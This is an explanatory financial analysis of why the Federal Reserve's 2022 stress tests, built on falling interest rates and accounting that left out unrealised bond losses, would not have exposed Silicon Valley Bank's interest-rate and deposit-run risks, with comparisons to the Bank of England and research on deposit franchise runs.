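The Fed could have made a different choice under its own policy statement. The statement acknowledges that some past recessions came with very high interest rates. It also tells the Fed to add "salient risks" that past recessions would not capture, and in a long boom to lean towards including risks of uncertain importance. In 2022 the Fed added heavier losses on commercial property, assuming that people would keep working from home. It did not add persistent inflation, and in the scenario inflation drops from about 8 percent to about 1 percent within three quarters.

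Steven Kelly, a researcher at the Yale Program on Financial Stability, called this a missed opportunity in a Bloomberg article carried by CU Times (2023). He argued that the danger from rising rates was already clear when the Fed published the 2022 scenarios. He also doubted that a stress test was the right tool for finding Silicon Valley Bank's problems, which he thought were inherent to its business model.

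### The scenarios and what happened

The table compares the two scenarios in the Federal Reserve's *2022 Stress Test Scenarios* (2022) with actual interest rates. The actual Treasury yields come from the historical data in the Fed's *2023 Stress Test Scenarios* (2023). All Treasury figures are quarterly averages. The last column shows the federal funds target range, the Fed's policy rate, at the end of each quarter.

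| 2022, percent | 3-month Treasury, severely adverse | 3-month, baseline | 3-month, actual | 10-year Treasury, severely adverse | 10-year, baseline | 10-year, actual | Federal funds target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.25–0.50 |
| Second quarter | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.50–1.75 |
| Third quarter | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.00–3.25 |
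| Fourth quarter | 0.1 | 0.7 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 4.25–4.50 |

Banks noticed the gap early. *2022 Stress Test Results and Emerging Headwinds* (2022), a note by the American Bankers Association, compared the scenario with events in the first half of the year. Most variables were far milder than in the scenario. Unemployment, for example, was 3.6 percent in May, while the scenario had 8.1 percent for that quarter. But interest rates had risen above their scenario values "by a wide margin", and the scenario did not test the effects of rising rates.

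The baseline scenario roughly follows the consensus of professional forecasters. It serves as a comparison for the severely adverse scenario and has no effect on capital requirements. In the 2022 baseline, interest rates rose, though far less than they did in reality. A bank's long-term bonds would therefore have fared worse in the baseline than in the severely adverse scenario.

The next table shows how much this matters for two bond portfolios, one with a duration of 2 and one with a duration of 6, which is close to the figure for the largest part of Silicon Valley Bank's holdings. The ten-year yield was 1.6 percent at the end of 2021. The table multiplies each portfolio's duration by the change in that yield over 2022, and assumes that all other yields moved by the same amount.

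| Path for 2022 | Change in ten-year yield, percentage points | Value of short bonds (duration 2) | Value of long bonds (duration 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely adverse | −0.8 | +1.6% | +4.8% |
| Baseline | +0.5 | −1.0% | −3.0% |
| Actual | +2.3 | −4.6% | −13.8% |

The long bonds do best in the severely adverse scenario and worst in the other two cases.

The calculation is too simple for mortgage-backed securities such as Silicon Valley Bank's. When rates fall, homeowners refinance and repay their old loans early, which limits the bondholder's gain. When rates rise, they keep their low-rate loans, so the bond's duration grows as its price falls. In the 2022 scenario, the gap between mortgage rates and Treasury yields also widened, which would probably have reduced the gain further. A scenario with falling rates therefore also gives little indication of how large the loss would be if rates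 rose.

One part of the 2022 test, the market shock for banks with large trading operations, did have Treasury yields rising, especially for longer maturities. A big bank could therefore lose money on a Treasury bond in its trading book and gain on an identical bond in its investment portfolio within the same test. The shock did not apply to Category IV banks, so Silicon Valley Bank's group would not have faced it even if included in the test.

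In the 2023 severely adverse scenario, rates had much further to fall. The three-month yield fell from 4 percent to 0.1 percent in three quarters, and the ten-year yield from 3.9 percent to 0.8 percent in two. The Federal Reserve explained that the higher starting point let rates "decline more forcefully" in response to the recession. By the same rough calculation, the bonds with a duration of 6 would gain almost 19 percent.

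These gains may have offset some of the effect of a harsher recession. House prices fell by 38 percent in the 2023 scenario, compared with 28.5 percent in the 2022 scenario, and unemployment also rose by more. Yet the tested banks' combined CET1 ratio fell by at most 2.5 percentage points, down from 2.7 in 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications*. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Fed tested 34 banks in 2022 and 23 in 2023.

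### The rising-rate scenarios of 2013 and 2015

The Fed had tested banks against rising interest rates before. The Dodd-Frank Act originally required at least three scenarios: baseline, adverse and severely adverse. The Fed had considerable freedom in writing the adverse scenario, which was the middle one in severity.

The 2013 policy statement lists several options for the adverse scenario. The Fed could scale down the severely adverse scenario to a half or two-thirds of its strength, although it thought this was unlikely to be very informative. It could base the scenario on a past episode, such as the stagflation of 1974 or the high inflation of the late 1970s. Or it could use the scenario to explore risks that would make the severely adverse scenario implausibly harsh. One of its examples was a shift in the yield curve (the pattern of interest rates across short and long maturities) that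 would be unusual in a recession.

In both 2013 and 2015, the adverse scenario combined a mild recession with inflation above 4 percent, and short-term Treasury yields rose to 2.5 percent within a year. In the 2015 scenario, they then rose almost three more points over the following two years, CU Times reports. That would have taken them above 5 percent, slightly higher than the actual three-month yield in early March 2023. The scenario differed mainly in speed, spreading over three years a rise that actually took about one.

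The 31 banks tested in 2015, which did not include Silicon Valley Bank, all passed. This is some evidence that large banks can survive a big rise in rates. A bank with many floating-rate loans earns more when rates go up, especially if it can keep paying its depositors very little. But the result is weak evidence about a bank that has put most of its money into fixed-rate bonds and whose depositors may leave.

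### From three scenarios to two

The 2018 Act cut the minimum number of scenarios from three to two by removing the adverse one, which the Fed had sometimes used to test rising rates. In most years little was lost, because the adverse scenario was a milder recession and running it meant extra work for banks and supervisors. Removing it made sense if a bank able to survive the severe recession could also survive the milder scenario, but that assumption fails when the milder scenario contains a different kind of shock, such as rising rates.

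The Act is only partly to blame, though. The Fed still had the adverse scenario in 2016, 2017 and 2018, but did not use it to test rising rates in any of those years. The Act also set only a minimum number of scenarios. The Fed had already said in 2013 that some years might call for additional ones, for instance if it saw several large risks that had little to do with one another.

It is less certain how far extra scenarios could determine capital requirements. The anonymous blog post *Quick Thoughts on the 2023 Stress* (bankregblog, 2023) guesses that the law would not be a definitive obstacle to the Fed using several scenarios for this purpose. The Fed added a rising-rate market shock for the largest banks in 2023, but only for information.

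### The Bank of England's choice

The Bank of England wrote a very different scenario for its 2022/23 stress test. When it published the scenario in September 2022, its policy rate was 2.25 percent. In the scenario, that rate rose to 6 percent early in 2023. Inflation peaked at 17 percent, unemployment rose to 8.5 percent and house prices fell by 31 percent. Borrowers therefore faced job losses and higher interest payments at the same time.

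The Bank of England published the results in July 2023. The combined CET1 ratio of the eight banks fell to a low of 10.8 percent, well above the 6.9 percent needed to pass, and none failed the test. The actual policy rate reached 5.25 percent that August, so the scenario was plausible.

The British authorities wrote their scenario seven months after the Fed wrote its scenario of February 2022, so they had seen more inflation. A fairer comparison is with the Fed's scenario of February 2023, which came five months after the British one and still had rates falling. The British test shows that a recession scenario can coherently include higher interest rates, because a central bank may have to raise rates while unemployment is rising if inflation caused the recession. This does not mean that such a test would have exposed the weaknesses of a bank like Silicon Valley Bank, since large British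 banks have a different mix of assets and depositors.

### What a single direction hides

Each variable in a scenario goes up or down, and the test measures losses only for that direction. This is usually harmless for credit losses, because hardly any bank makes money when its borrowers lose their jobs. But a rise or a fall in interest rates hurts some banks and helps others. If rates fall in every scenario that counts, the more a bank would lose from a rise, the safer it looks.

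This can affect capital requirements. Suppose two banks each hold AFS bonds equal to 20 percent of their risk-weighted assets, and both count gains and losses on those bonds in their capital. The first bank's bonds have a duration of 2, and the second's have a duration of 6. In the 2026 scenario, the ten-year yield falls by 1.8 points. The first bank gains about 3.6 percent on its bonds, which adds 0.7 points to its capital ratio before tax. The second gains about 10.8 percent, which adds 2.2 points. The second bank's stress capital buffer could then be as much as 1.5 points smaller, if the buffer stayed above the 2.5 percent floor and the bank kept the whole gain when its capital ratio was lowest. If rates rose by 1.8 points instead, bond losses would lower the second bank's capital ratio by 1.5 points more than the first's.

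A bank that expects interest rates to keep falling in the scenarios has a reason to prefer longer bonds, even if it isn't trying to exploit the stress tests. Several commenters on the 2013 policy wanted scenarios to be more predictable, but the Federal Reserve replied that it needed flexibility to capture emerging risks. Its scenarios then varied in many details, but the direction of rates in the severely adverse scenario became one of their most predictable features.

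The Fed's defence is that the test had a narrower purpose. It grew out of the 2008 crisis, in which banks lost huge sums on bad loans and trading positions. According to the 2013 statement, the test focuses mainly on these two risks, supervisors examine others separately, and no single test can cover everything. On this view, interest-rate risk belonged to ordinary supervision, and the banking agencies had issued an advisory on it in 2010. A scenario that combined every danger would also be too extreme to produce a sensible capital requirement.

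This explains why the Fed chose a recession, and it is a good reason not to treat the test as a measure of a bank's overall health. But the test does include interest-rate risk in one direction only, because the Fed's models count the gains that some banks make on bonds when rates fall. Leaving out those gains would create a different imbalance if the test still counted the income that banks lose on floating-rate loans when rates fall. A second scenario with rising rates would deal with both problems, but it would take more work.

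Relying on ordinary supervision also assumes that supervisors will act. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, pointed out in the same Bloomberg article that the Fed knew rates were rising because it was raising them. It also supervised a bank with a very large holding of mortgage-backed securities. It did not need a stress test to connect those facts. This supports the Fed's claim that other tools were available, but makes its failure to use them in time harder to excuse. A rising-rate scenario would at least have produced a loss estimate for every tested bank, whether or not an examiner asked for one.

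### The same direction in 2026

The Fed has continued to build its scenarios around recessions since the bank's failure. The Federal Reserve's *2025 Stress Test Scenarios* (2025) describes a severe global recession in which U.S. unemployment rises by 5.9 percentage points to 10 percent. Rates fell again in the 2026 scenario, and the ten-year yield dropped about twice as much as its largest drop in the 2022 scenario.

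Falling rates in the Fed's scenarios raise the value of banks' bonds. Rates fell less in the 2026 scenario than in the 2025 one, so the Fed reported smaller bond gains, which made the test harder on this point. A rise in rates would have turned the gains into losses.

In November 2025 the Fed proposed changes to its scenario policy that would refine the recession approach, not replace it (Federal Register, 2025). The new public comment process covers the character and design of the severely adverse scenario, as the Federal Reserve's *2026 Scenario Review of Comments* shows. Each year, before the scenario is final, anyone can now ask the Fed to test a rise in interest rates.

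## What the test would have shown if the bank had taken it

Testing a rise in interest rates would not have been enough to expose Silicon Valley Bank's weakness, because supervisory stress tests track regulatory capital, and the bank's regulatory capital left out the unrealised losses on its bonds. The market value of those bonds could have collapsed in that scenario while the capital ratio barely moved.

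The calculation below shows the effect under four sets of assumptions, using the group's figures from the end of 2022, the last full accounts before the bank failed. It is only an illustration, since the Fed's models project losses and income in far more detail.

| End of 2022 | $ million |
|---|---|
| CET1 capital | 13,697 |
| Risk-weighted assets | 113,628 |
| AFS bonds, at cost | 28,602 |
| AFS bonds, market value | 26,069 |
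| Unrealised loss on AFS bonds | 2,533 |
| HTM bonds, at cost | 91,327 |
| HTM bonds, market value | 76,169 |
| Unrealised loss on HTM bonds | 15,158 |

The capital and AFS figures come from the Federal Reserve's review, and the risk-weighted assets and HTM figures come from SVB Financial Group's 2022 annual report. The unrealised AFS and HTM losses total $17.7 billion, $4 billion more than the group's CET1 capital.

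### A recession with falling rates

In the Fed's 2022 severely adverse scenario, banks lose money mainly because borrowers default, and SVB's loans were a small share of its assets, about a third, or $74 billion. More than half of that lending had gone to private equity and venture capital funds, mostly through credit lines that the funds repay when their investors hand over money they have already promised. Only 9 percent of the lending had gone to companies that might need to raise more money from investors before they could repay.

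If the group had lost 6 percent of its loans over the nine quarters of the test, its losses would have been about $4.5 billion. In 2021, when interest rates were near zero as they are in the scenario, it earned about $1.5 billion before tax, loan-loss provisions and gains on investments. At that pace, it would have earned $3.4 billion over nine quarters. Its capital would then have dropped by about $1 billion, and its CET1 ratio would have fallen from 12.1 to 11.2 percent.

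A fall of 0.9 points is well below the 2.5 percent floor for the stress capital buffer. The group paid no dividends on its common shares, so the dividend part of the formula would probably have added nothing. Its buffer would have been 2.5 percent, the same as it had without taking the test.

The 6 percent loss rate is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If the group had earned nothing for nine quarters, it would have had to lose 7.7 percent of its loans before its ratio fell to 7 percent, the level it needed to avoid restrictions on dividends, and 11.6 percent before it fell to the 4.5 percent minimum. The Fed's models might have projected heavy losses on loans to start-ups, and the group could also have lost money on its venture capital stakes and undrawn credit lines, but it had a lot of room to absorb losses.

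*Would Stress Tests Have Prevented the Failure of SVB?*, an opinion article in Mises Wire, which a free-market institute publishes, also concludes that the bank would probably have passed the 2022 test easily. It notes that the bank had a high capital ratio and held 59 percent of its assets in bonds and 31 percent in loans. The article bases its conclusion on the balance sheet, not a simulation, and concedes that nobody can know for sure.

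Falling rates would also have raised the value of the group's bonds. The AFS bonds had an average duration of 3.6 years, so the 0.8-point fall in the scenario would have added about $750 million to their value. But this gain would not have counted towards the group's capital, for the same reason that its bond losses did not.

### Rising rates, with no bond losses counted

The reason is the AOCI opt-out, which under the 2019 rules gave banks below the top two categories a one-time choice to leave unrealised gains and losses on AFS bonds out of their regulatory capital. Silicon Valley Bank's group had opted out. Unrealised losses on HTM bonds stay out of regulatory capital at every bank.

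This scenario happened in 2022. The ten-year Treasury yield rose by 2.3 percentage points, and the group's unrealised bond losses grew from $1.1 billion to $17.7 billion. Its CET1 ratio fell only from 12.09 percent to 12.05 percent. CET1 capital rose by $1.5 billion because the group made a profit, but risk-weighted assets grew slightly faster.

A stress test with rising rates could still have revealed part of the problem through the bank's income. The HTM bonds yielded 1.66 percent on average, while the group's short-term borrowing cost 4.39 percent at the end of 2022. At those rates, financing $10 billion of the bonds with short-term borrowing loses about $273 million a year. If the group had needed to finance its whole HTM portfolio this way, it would have lost $2.5 billion a year, more than the $2.2 billion it earned before tax in 2022.

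An unrealised loss on a bond is roughly the present value of the gap between the bond's interest and market rates over its remaining life. A nine-quarter projection would therefore include some of the loss, but only if the Fed's models assumed that the bank would soon have to pay close to market rates for its funding. In 2022 the bank paid its depositors only about half a percent on average, so a model based on recent experience would have projected healthy profits.

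### AFS losses counted

Under the rules in force before the 2019 changes, the group's foreign business would have made it subject to stricter capital accounting from 2021, without the opt-out. The Federal Reserve calculated that, after tax and some small adjustments, the AFS losses would have cut CET1 capital at the end of 2022 by $1.88 billion, to $11.8 billion, and the CET1 ratio to 10.4 percent.

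That is noticeably lower than 12.1 percent but still well above the required 7 percent. A supervisor who saw only this number would have had little reason for alarm.

The group came close to this position on 8 March 2023, when it announced the sale of $21 billion of AFS bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion. If nothing else had changed since December, the sale would have lowered its ratio to about 10.5 percent. The $2.25 billion of new shares it hoped to sell would then have raised the ratio back above 12 percent. Most of the fall in the bonds' price had happened months earlier, but under the opt-out the loss reduced the group's capital only when it sold them.

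Counting AFS losses all along might have helped, because a loss that emerges over four quarters is less frightening than one announced on a single Wednesday afternoon. The group would have watched its ratio fall during 2022 and could have raised capital while its customers were still calm. The Fed also suggests that the group might have raised more capital or made different business decisions.

But a bank that must count AFS losses can avoid doing so by labelling more of its bonds HTM. Silicon Valley Bank's group already favoured HTM. In 2021 it bought $85.5 billion of HTM bonds and $12.1 billion of AFS bonds, and moved another $8.8 billion from AFS to HTM. The label protected the shareholders' equity in its published accounts, but made no difference to its regulatory capital because of the opt-out. Without the opt-out, the label would have protected regulatory capital too, giving the group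 another reason to use it.

Other banks seem to have used the label in a similar way. *The not-so-hidden risks of 'hidden-to-maturity' accounting* (2024), a paper on depositor runs, cites research by João Granja that found that banks with less capital and many uninsured deposits used HTM accounting more. The paper presumes that these banks wanted to protect their capital from falling bond prices. If so, the banks that used the label most were those least certain to be able to hold their bonds to maturity.

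### All bond losses counted

Subtracting both losses in full leaves the group with CET1 capital of −$4 billion and a ratio of −3.5 percent.

Tax relief would offset part of the loss, because a bank can deduct realised losses from taxable profits. The group applied a tax rate of about 27.4 percent to its AFS losses in 2022. At that rate, the HTM loss would be $11 billion after tax, leaving the group with about $800 million of CET1 capital, or 0.7 percent of its risk-weighted assets. At the 21 percent federal rate alone, its CET1 capital would be slightly below zero. Even 0.7 percent is a generous estimate, because a tax saving has value only if the bank goes on to earn profits, and capital rules limit how much of it the bank may count.

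| Assumptions | CET1 capital, $ billion | CET1 ratio, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Recession with falling rates; no bond losses counted | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Rising rates; no bond losses counted | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| Rising rates; AFS losses counted, after tax | 11.8 | 10.4 |
| Rising rates; AFS and HTM losses counted, after tax | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Rising rates; AFS and HTM losses counted, before tax | −4.0 | −3.5 |

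The rows with rising rates leave out loan losses and future income, so they are not full stress tests. They do show that most of the fall in the ratio comes from the accounting choice to count HTM losses, which takes off almost ten points after tax. Changing the direction of interest rates does very little by itself.

Better accounting alone would not have been enough either. A test in June 2022 would have started from the balance sheet at the end of 2021, when the group had only $1.1 billion of unrealised losses. Counting all of them, after tax, would have lowered the starting ratio from 12.1 percent to 11.3 percent. The falling rates in the scenario would then have erased the losses.

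To catch the problem in June 2022, the Fed would have needed both a scenario with rising rates and a measure of capital that included the resulting losses. At the end of 2021, the HTM bonds had a duration of 4.1 years and the AFS bonds 3.5 years. A simple duration estimate gives a further loss of about $11.4 billion for a 2.3-point rise in rates. After tax, and combined with existing losses, this would have reduced the CET1 ratio to roughly 3 percent, below the 4.5 percent minimum.

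That estimate of $9.2 billion is too low. The unrealised loss on the HTM bonds grew by $14.2 billion in 2022, even though the portfolio shrank. Their duration lengthened from 4.1 to 6.2 years as homeowners stopped refinancing. But even on the crude estimate, the bank would have failed the test nine months before the run.

### Why banks may leave the losses out

One justification for an accounting rule that lets a bank ignore a $15 billion loss on its bonds is that the bonds will be repaid in full. Another is that counting every change in price would make the bank's capital fluctuate for reasons that may have nothing to do with whether it can pay its debts.

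The better justification concerns deposits. A bank's accounts show deposits at face value, but deposits that pay little interest are worth more to the bank when market rates are high. Marking down the bonds for higher rates without adjusting the deposits makes the bank look weaker than it is.

*Deposit Franchise Runs* (Drechsler, Savov and colleagues, 2025) shows how large this effect can be. The deposit beta, the share of a rise in market rates that a bank passes on to its depositors, has historically been about 0.4. When market rates rise from zero to 5 percent, the bank therefore pays depositors about 2 percent and keeps a margin of 3 percent.

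American banks had about $17 trillion in deposits, so a margin of 3 percent on them came to $510 billion a year. The banks also had $17 trillion in long-term loans and securities, with an average duration of about four years. Long-term rates rose by about 2.5 percentage points, which implies a loss of $1.7 trillion on these assets, compared with $2.2 trillion of bank equity. At $510 billion a year, the extra profit on deposits would make up for this loss in a little over three years.

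This may be why bank shares held up during 2022 even as losses mounted. Investors could see that banks had lost a great deal on their old bonds, but also that profits were holding steady.

The present value of these future profits on deposits is the deposit franchise. In the model used by Drechsler and colleagues, the value for each dollar of deposits is:

**Franchise value = [(1 − beta) × market rate − operating cost] ÷ (market rate + decay rate)**

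The numerator is the bank's yearly profit on each dollar of deposits, after operating costs such as branches and payment systems. The decay rate is the share of deposits that leave each year for ordinary reasons, which the paper takes to be 10 percent. Dividing the numerator by the sum of the market rate and the decay rate gives the present value of a profit that fades over time.

The paper's average figures for uninsured deposits show how sensitive this value is to interest rates. In December 2021, the beta was 0.34, the ten-year market rate was 1.52 percent and the operating cost was 0.94 percent, so a dollar of deposits was worth about half a cent to the bank beyond its face value. By February 2023, the market rate was 3.92 percent and the beta was 0.37, for which the same formula gives 11 cents per dollar.

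Long-term bonds can therefore be a sensible investment for a bank. When rates rise, it loses on its bonds and gains on its deposits, and the reverse happens when rates fall. On this view, HTM accounting leaves out a loss and a gain that roughly cancel, and a bank that looks reckless based on its bonds alone may be well hedged.

### What happens when depositors leave

The hedge works only while depositors keep their money in the bank. A bank that buys an interest-rate swap, a contract whose value rises with rates, can hold the other side to its terms, but depositors have not agreed to stay. If they withdraw their money, the bank loses the future profit it expected to earn from them and still has the loss on its bonds.

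Silicon Valley Bank had about $163 billion of uninsured deposits at the end of 2022. At the average value of 11 cents per dollar, they would have been worth about $18 billion to the bank, almost the same as its unrealised losses on bonds. The match is partly luck, because the 11-cent figure is an average for other banks, and Silicon Valley Bank had its own costs and customers. According to Drechsler and colleagues, its uninsured deposits were mostly business accounts with a very low beta, which would make them worth more.

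With these figures, the group starts with $13.7 billion of capital, loses $17.7 billion on its bonds and gains $18 billion on its uninsured deposits. That leaves it financially sound, with $14 billion of capital. If the uninsured depositors leave, the group loses the $18 billion gain and its capital falls to negative $4 billion.

Each depositor's best decision thus depends on what the others do. If the others stay, the bank is sound and there is no reason to leave, but if they run, the bank is insolvent and the slowest to withdraw may lose money. Both outcomes are self-fulfilling, and bad news can tip depositors from staying to running.

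In the classic economic account of a bank run, the bank fails because it has to sell good but illiquid loans quickly at a poor price. Silicon Valley Bank's bonds were mostly government-backed and easy to sell. A deposit franchise run can happen even when a bank can sell everything at the full market price, because at that price its assets no longer cover its deposits.

This also explains why the amount of uninsured deposits is by itself a poor guide to danger. Citigroup had a lot of them too, but Drechsler and colleagues point out that it paid close to market rates on them. It therefore had little franchise value to lose if they left. The banks most exposed to such a run have many uninsured deposits that pay very little, and long-term bonds that depend on those deposits staying cheap.

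A bank can label bonds HTM only if it is able to hold them until they are repaid. Silicon Valley Bank's group said in its annual report that it had moved the $8.8 billion of bonds to HTM in 2021 because it intended and was able to hold them, given its future liquidity needs and sources of funding. But 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, so that ability depended on its customers' confidence. A stress test that accepts the label relies on the bank's own judgement that its depositors will stay, in the situation where that judgement matters most.

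### How many other banks had the same problem

Unrealised losses were common. Bank of America did not suffer a run, although Mises Wire calculated that it would have lost 53 percent of its equity if it had marked its bonds to market. Its bonds had lost about the same share of their cost as Silicon Valley Bank's, but they made up only 26 percent of its assets.

Drechsler and colleagues tried to estimate which banks were in danger. Their sample contains 714 American commercial banks with at least $1 billion in assets, excluding specialised firms such as credit-card banks. For each bank, they sorted loans and securities by type and by the time until the interest rate next resets. They matched each group to a bond index of similar maturity and used the index's fall in price to estimate the bank's loss.

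The average bank lost 8.2 percent of its assets between December 2021 and February 2023. Counting these losses, and giving its deposits no extra value, would have reduced its equity from 10.3 percent of assets to 2 percent. By that standard, 26 percent of the banks in the sample were insolvent. The only large ones among them were Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic, another California bank that failed in 2023.

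The researchers next estimated the value of each bank's deposits. Banks do not report interest paid on insured and uninsured deposits separately, so the researchers inferred the difference by comparing banks with larger and smaller uninsured shares. They found that the deposit franchise had grown from about zero in 2021 to 11 percent of assets just before Silicon Valley Bank failed, more than enough to cover the average loss. They concluded that fewer than 1 percent of banks were exposed to a run, essentially those that failed.

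Jiang, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru also estimated each asset's loss from the time until its rate resets, but they reached a much more alarming conclusion. They found that the average bank had lost 9.2 percent of its assets, then tested whether the remaining assets would cover withdrawals of different sizes. According to Drechsler and colleagues, they found that a third of American banks were at risk of a run if the government did not intervene.

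The two teams broadly agree about the losses and mainly disagree about deposits. Jiang and co-authors did not estimate what deposits were worth to each bank. Leaving out that value seems too pessimistic for a bank with mostly insured deposits, because insured customers have little reason to leave and the profit on their accounts is fairly safe.

The lower estimate fits what happened, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. *Deposit Franchise Runs* identified Silicon Valley Bank after it had failed, since the paper's first draft is dated 22 March 2023. The government also guaranteed the uninsured deposits at two failed banks, and the Fed began lending to banks for up to a year against the face value of their bonds, whatever the market price. Such a loan lets a bank hold its bonds, as HTM accounting had assumed it could. Nobody knows how many banks would have faced runs without this help.

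The dispute matters little for Silicon Valley Bank, because its losses exceeded its capital and nearly all the deposits that might have offset those losses were uninsured.

### What the test could count instead

Counting all unrealised losses in every bank's capital would have exposed Silicon Valley Bank, but it would also have made many sound banks look close to failure. Drechsler and colleagues suggest that regulators instead count the losses on a bank's assets and the gain in value of its insured deposits, but not the gain on its uninsured deposits.

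By their average figures, a dollar of insured deposits was worth about 14 cents to a bank in February 2023. The average bank's insured deposits equalled roughly half its assets, so counting their value would raise its equity from 2 percent of assets to between 9 and 10 percent, enough to pass the test. Silicon Valley Bank had only about $10 billion of insured deposits, worth about $1.5 billion. Counting that value would raise its capital before tax from −$4 billion to −$2.5 billion, so it would still fail.

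The method would be difficult to apply because regulators would have to estimate the value of deposits, which have no market price. Deposit betas also change over time, and the estimate for uninsured deposits rose from 0.37 in early 2023 to 0.58 a year later. Banks would have a strong incentive to argue that their insured deposits have a low beta and a long life. The paper also acknowledges that its method would still overstate a bank's solvency when rates fall, because it would miss the decline in the value of uninsured deposits.

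Regulators also could not simply tell banks to buy shorter bonds. If rates fell, a bank with short bonds would earn less on both its bonds and its deposits, and might not cover the cost of its branches. In the model, no choice of bonds protects a bank with little capital and many cheap uninsured deposits from both a run if rates rise and insolvency if they fall.

More capital protects a bank against a run. Beyond what it needs to stay solvent when rates are very low, the bank needs enough capital to cover the most its uninsured deposits could be worth to it, since a run would destroy that value. In the paper's example, half of a bank's deposits are uninsured and have a beta of 0.5. The bank would need equity equal to 20 percent of its assets if interest rates could rise without limit, but 9 percent if a stress test assumed that rates would not go above 10 percent.

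The same formula gives a rough figure for Silicon Valley Bank. With 94 percent of deposits uninsured, an average beta of 0.37 and a maximum interest rate of only 5 percent, a bank would need equity of about 12 percent of its assets. Silicon Valley Bank's group had 7.6 percent, including preferred shares.

In July 2023 the Fed and the other federal bank regulators proposed a narrower reform, which would have ended the AOCI opt-out for banks with $100 billion or more in assets. It would have left HTM losses out of capital, so under its terms Silicon Valley Bank's group would have reported a capital ratio of about 10.4 percent at the end of 2022. The regulators did not adopt the rule in that form, and in the Fed's 2026 stress test, gains on AFS bonds still counted as capital only for certain large banks.

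Michael Barr, who led the Fed's review of the failure, raised the HTM question about liquidity instead. *The not-so-hidden risks of 'hidden-to-maturity' accounting* quotes his conclusion that regulators should re-examine HTM bonds and the stability of uninsured deposits in liquidity rules and in banks' internal liquidity stress tests. Those rules address whether a bank can raise enough cash to pay departing depositors, so the market price of an HTM bond matters as soon as the bank has to sell it or borrow against it.

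## The bank's own interest-rate and liquidity tests

Silicon Valley Bank ran its own tests for a rise in interest rates and a loss of deposits, the two dangers that the supervisory stress test left out. Some results were bad long before the run. In 2022 managers twice responded to a bad result by changing the assumptions behind it, which improved the figures without making the bank safer.

### Income and economic value

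Banks usually measure interest-rate risk in two ways. The first uses net interest income, which is what the bank earns on its loans and bonds minus what it pays on deposits and borrowing. The bank assumes that rates rise or fall by, say, one or two percentage points and projects the effect on this income over the next year.

The other measure is the economic value of equity (EVE), which covers the whole life of the bank's assets and liabilities:

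**EVE = present value of assets − present value of liabilities**

The bank applies a change in rates here too, and works out how much EVE rises or falls.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. For example, a bank might have $40 of floating-rate loans, $60 of fixed-rate bonds with a duration of 6, and $90 of deposits, leaving $10 of equity. If rates rise by one point and the bank passes 20 percent of the rise on to depositors, its loans earn 40 cents more a year and its deposits cost 18 cents more, so its income rises by 22 cents. But its bonds lose 6 percent of their value, or $3.60, which is more than a third of its equity. The one-year income test misses this loss because the bonds still pay the same interest.

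Silicon Valley Bank's managers paid most attention to income. The bank had many floating-rate loans, and most of its deposits had traditionally paid no interest, so its models showed income rising with rates. *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, another chapter of the Federal Reserve's review, reports that the bank's board limited risk to net interest income but set no limit for EVE in its statement of how much risk it would accept. The income limit applied only to a one-point fall in rates spread over 12 months. Because the fall was gradual, rates averaged only about half a point lower over the year, which made the test roughly half as hard as one with an immediate fall. The Fed's severely adverse scenario also assumed falling rates.

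The bank calculated EVE and had internal limits for it. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* reports that the bank breached its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off from 2017. An internal chart of the effect of a one-point rise in rates shows breaches for most of the period from September 2020 to October 2022. Managers told the board's risk committee about the breaches, but the Fed found no evidence that the full board knew. Fed examiners saw the breaches in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and a Fed surveillance report mentioned them in late 2021.

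If a bank breaches a limit for years, either it is taking too much risk or the limit is too strict. Silicon Valley Bank doesn't seem to have worked out which. The Fed found no sign that managers had reviewed the limits since at least 2018. Still, the EVE results had the direction right, showing that the bank would lose value if rates rose.

Silicon Valley Bank voluntarily published its economic value of equity (EVE) for ten years, according to Bloomberg Tax's *SVB’s 10-K omitted voluntary risk metric it had used for a decade*. Bank Director's *Rising Rates, Bank Failures Highlight EVE’s Strengths, Limits* reports that the bank left EVE out of its 2022 annual report, which it filed weeks before it failed.

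### A longer assumed life for deposits

To calculate EVE, a bank has to estimate how long its deposits will stay. Customers can empty a current account on any day, so its contractual duration is close to zero, but many leave their money there for years. When rates rise, the present value of what the bank owes its depositors falls, and this gain from the deposit franchise offsets some of the loss on its bonds. The longer the bank assumes that deposits will stay, the bigger the offset.

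The table shows this for the small bank above when rates rise by one point.

| Assumed duration of deposits | Loss on bonds | Fall in value of deposits owed | Fall in EVE | Share of EVE lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.60 | $0.90 | $2.70 | 27% |
| 3 | $3.60 | $2.70 | $0.90 | 9% |

If the bank's limit is a loss of 20 percent, then with the same bonds and customers it breaches the limit under the first assumption and comfortably meets it under the second.

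In April 2022, Silicon Valley Bank lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits, citing a consultant's study and its own analysis. The change temporarily ended the breach of its limit on economic value of equity (EVE), but the Federal Reserve observed that "no risk had been taken off the balance sheet".

The Fed objected that Silicon Valley Bank had little evidence for the long life it assumed for its deposits, though such assumptions are often realistic. Much of the money had arrived in the previous two or three years, so the bank had hardly any record of how long depositors would leave it there when rates rose. Its customers were also unlike those of other banks. Higher rates give depositors a reason to move their money sooner, so the bank was lengthening its estimate at a time when deposits were likely to leave faster.

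The bank discussed the change with supervisors in January 2022, before making it. They recorded no concern at the time, but the Fed's review later concluded that the change did not match the bank's actual experience with deposits.

### The removal of the hedges

The bank also held hedges, contracts that protected its income against rising rates. It began removing them in March 2022, the month the Fed started raising rates, and removed the last in July.

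Managers worried that rates would fall. Parts of the yield curve had inverted, meaning some longer-term rates had dropped below shorter-term ones, which often happens before a recession. If a recession came and rates fell, the hedges would hold down the bank's income. The hedges had also gained value as rates rose, so the bank could take a profit by closing them. By July managers were thinking about buying hedges against a fall in rates.

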